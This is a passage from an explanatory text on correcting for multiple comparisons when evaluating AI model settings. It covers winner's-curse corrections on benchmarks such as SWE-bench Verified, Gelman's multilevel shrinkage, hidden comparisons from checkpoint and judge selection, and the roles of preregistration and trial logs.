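where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark and m the number in each resample. For SWE-bench Verified, N is 500 and m is 268. An ordinary bootstrap would draw all 500, but it treats small gaps between the leading models as real when they may be luck. A smaller resample contains more noise, which drowns out those gaps, and the factor √(m/N) scales the result back to the full benchmark.

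The method allows any correlation between models on the same task but assumes independent tasks and a fixed list of models. Its proof also assumes that models are either exactly tied or clearly different in performance. Xu and colleagues checked it on 14 benchmarks by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring the selected ones on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, it removed most of the average bias, which fell from 1.41 to 0.21 points, but reduced the typical error of a single winner's score only from 1.97 to 1.55.

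Corrections for the full benchmarks ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest was for a benchmark with 50 tasks and 81 models, which is close in size to the running example.

Near-tied models remain hard to rank after the correction. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two models each lose 0.9 points, so they are still tied. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-ranked model came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues group models whose plausible ranks overlap, which puts 13 of the 173 models in the top group. If the range of plausible ranks covers 95% of the resamples instead of 80%, the top group grows to 24. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks have more than one model in the top group.

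A developer can apply the same method to a steering screen and report a group of leading settings instead of a single winner. The correction accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn; Xu and colleagues did not generate new answers or rerun the judges. They also warn that the method can overcorrect when true differences are about as large as the noise.

### Whether to correct at all

A developer who must pick one setting and has no reason to prefer the baseline can argue that no correction is needed, because the top scorer is the best choice whether or not its lead is significant. Waiting for significance can also mean missing real gains, as happened with the McNemar test in Hu and Tang's loops on TREC.

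The argument for correcting is that uncorrected results can mislead other people. If a paper reports a gain with p = 0.009 and leaves out the other 109 settings, readers will take it as strong evidence and may spend money on reproducing or deploying the method. Xu and colleagues make this argument about leaderboards, which influence purchases, research funding and claims of record performance. They advise developers to claim a new record only if the lead is larger than the estimated inflation.

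Gelman and colleagues accept that many comparisons cause problems but reject the usual corrections. They doubt that a true effect is ever exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about getting the sign or size of an effect wrong. They recommend fitting one multilevel model to all the comparisons. The model estimates how much the true effects vary and pulls the estimates closer together when they vary less, which is a form of shrinkage.

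In their simplest model, the difference between two settings, measured in standard errors, shrinks by the factor

1/√(1 + e²/s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true scores. With e = 6.5 and s = 5 points, the factor is 0.61, so the measured difference must exceed 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96 before the developer can be confident of its sign. With s = 10, 2.3 standard errors are enough, and with s = 2 it takes 6.7. The correction therefore depends on how much the settings differ, while Bonferroni's depends on how many there are.

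Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools whose true effects differed little compared with the noise. Compared with no correction, a multilevel model reduced the share of comparisons between schools that were significant from 7% to 0.5%, and raised the share of those with the right sign from 63% to 89%. The share of simulations with at least one significant comparison fell from 47% to 5%. When true differences are large, the model can be less strict than the usual corrections. In a comparison of maths scores between US states, it supported more confident conclusions than a false discovery rate correction did.

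The multilevel approach works only if the model fits. *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states that its results assume the prior distribution and the model of the data are correct. For the model to fit a steering screen, the developer first has to leave out the strengths that break the text. Gelman and colleagues concede that a Bonferroni correction may be reasonable when true effects are very close to zero. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014) quotes Gelman's later remark that, ironically, he now spends a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons.

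Much of the disagreement disappears once the developer separates choosing a setting from claiming that it works. The developer can choose the top-scoring setting without a corrected p-value, although replacing a trusted default may require a threshold. Claiming that the setting works requires a correction, a multilevel estimate or a single test on fresh questions.

### Uncounted comparisons

Every correction depends on knowing how many comparisons the developer made, and the results table rarely lists them all. Suppose a developer compares four sets of reward weights, each at five training checkpoints, with three evaluation prompts and two judges. The table may show only four rows, but the developer made 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 comparisons. Many of these are closely related, so a Bonferroni correction for 120 tests would be too strict, but a correction for four would be too weak.

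Gelman and colleagues describe a published claim that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. The study rated attractiveness on a five-point scale in several survey waves. Gelman and colleagues count 20 reasonable ways to compare the groups. With 20 comparisons, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0025, so the result is no longer significant.

The multiple comparisons problem can arise even if the developer doesn't run every comparison. If they would have switched to another judge after a disappointing result, the comparison with that judge was part of the search, even if the first result was good enough to stop. A blog post on applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure recommends counting every result that you would have wanted to discuss if it had been strong.

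Choosing the best checkpoint also inflates a score. If five checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best one looks about 0.8 points better than it is. Giving the baseline the same choice of five checkpoints cancels this advantage on average. Discarding runs inflates scores too. If a developer trains three seeds per set of weights and drops the lowest as a failed run, the average of the other two is about 0.3 points too high, even if the seeds differ only by chance.

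Preregistration means writing down the settings, main metric, checkpoint rule, judge and stopping rule before seeing any results. It fixes the number of comparisons in advance and prevents the developer from switching to whichever judge or prompt gives the best result. The developer can still explore further, as long as they report those results separately.

A log of all trials is more practical when the search changes as it goes. It should include abandoned runs and the reason for stopping each one. If the log stores each trial's result on every question, the developer can run the maximum test over all trials, not just the reported ones, or fit a multilevel model to them. Gelman (2017) recommends the multilevel model over picking out a few comparisons and adjusting their p-values. Kelkar and colleagues apply Holm's correction in their sycophancy study and also disclose that their main results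 are a subset of a 24-condition experiment, so readers can judge how much selection took place.

A log can't show what the developer would have tried if the results had been different, and it has no final scores for runs that stopped early. Preregistration can't correct for a judge that favours one setting, because it only commits the developer to the wrong metric in advance.
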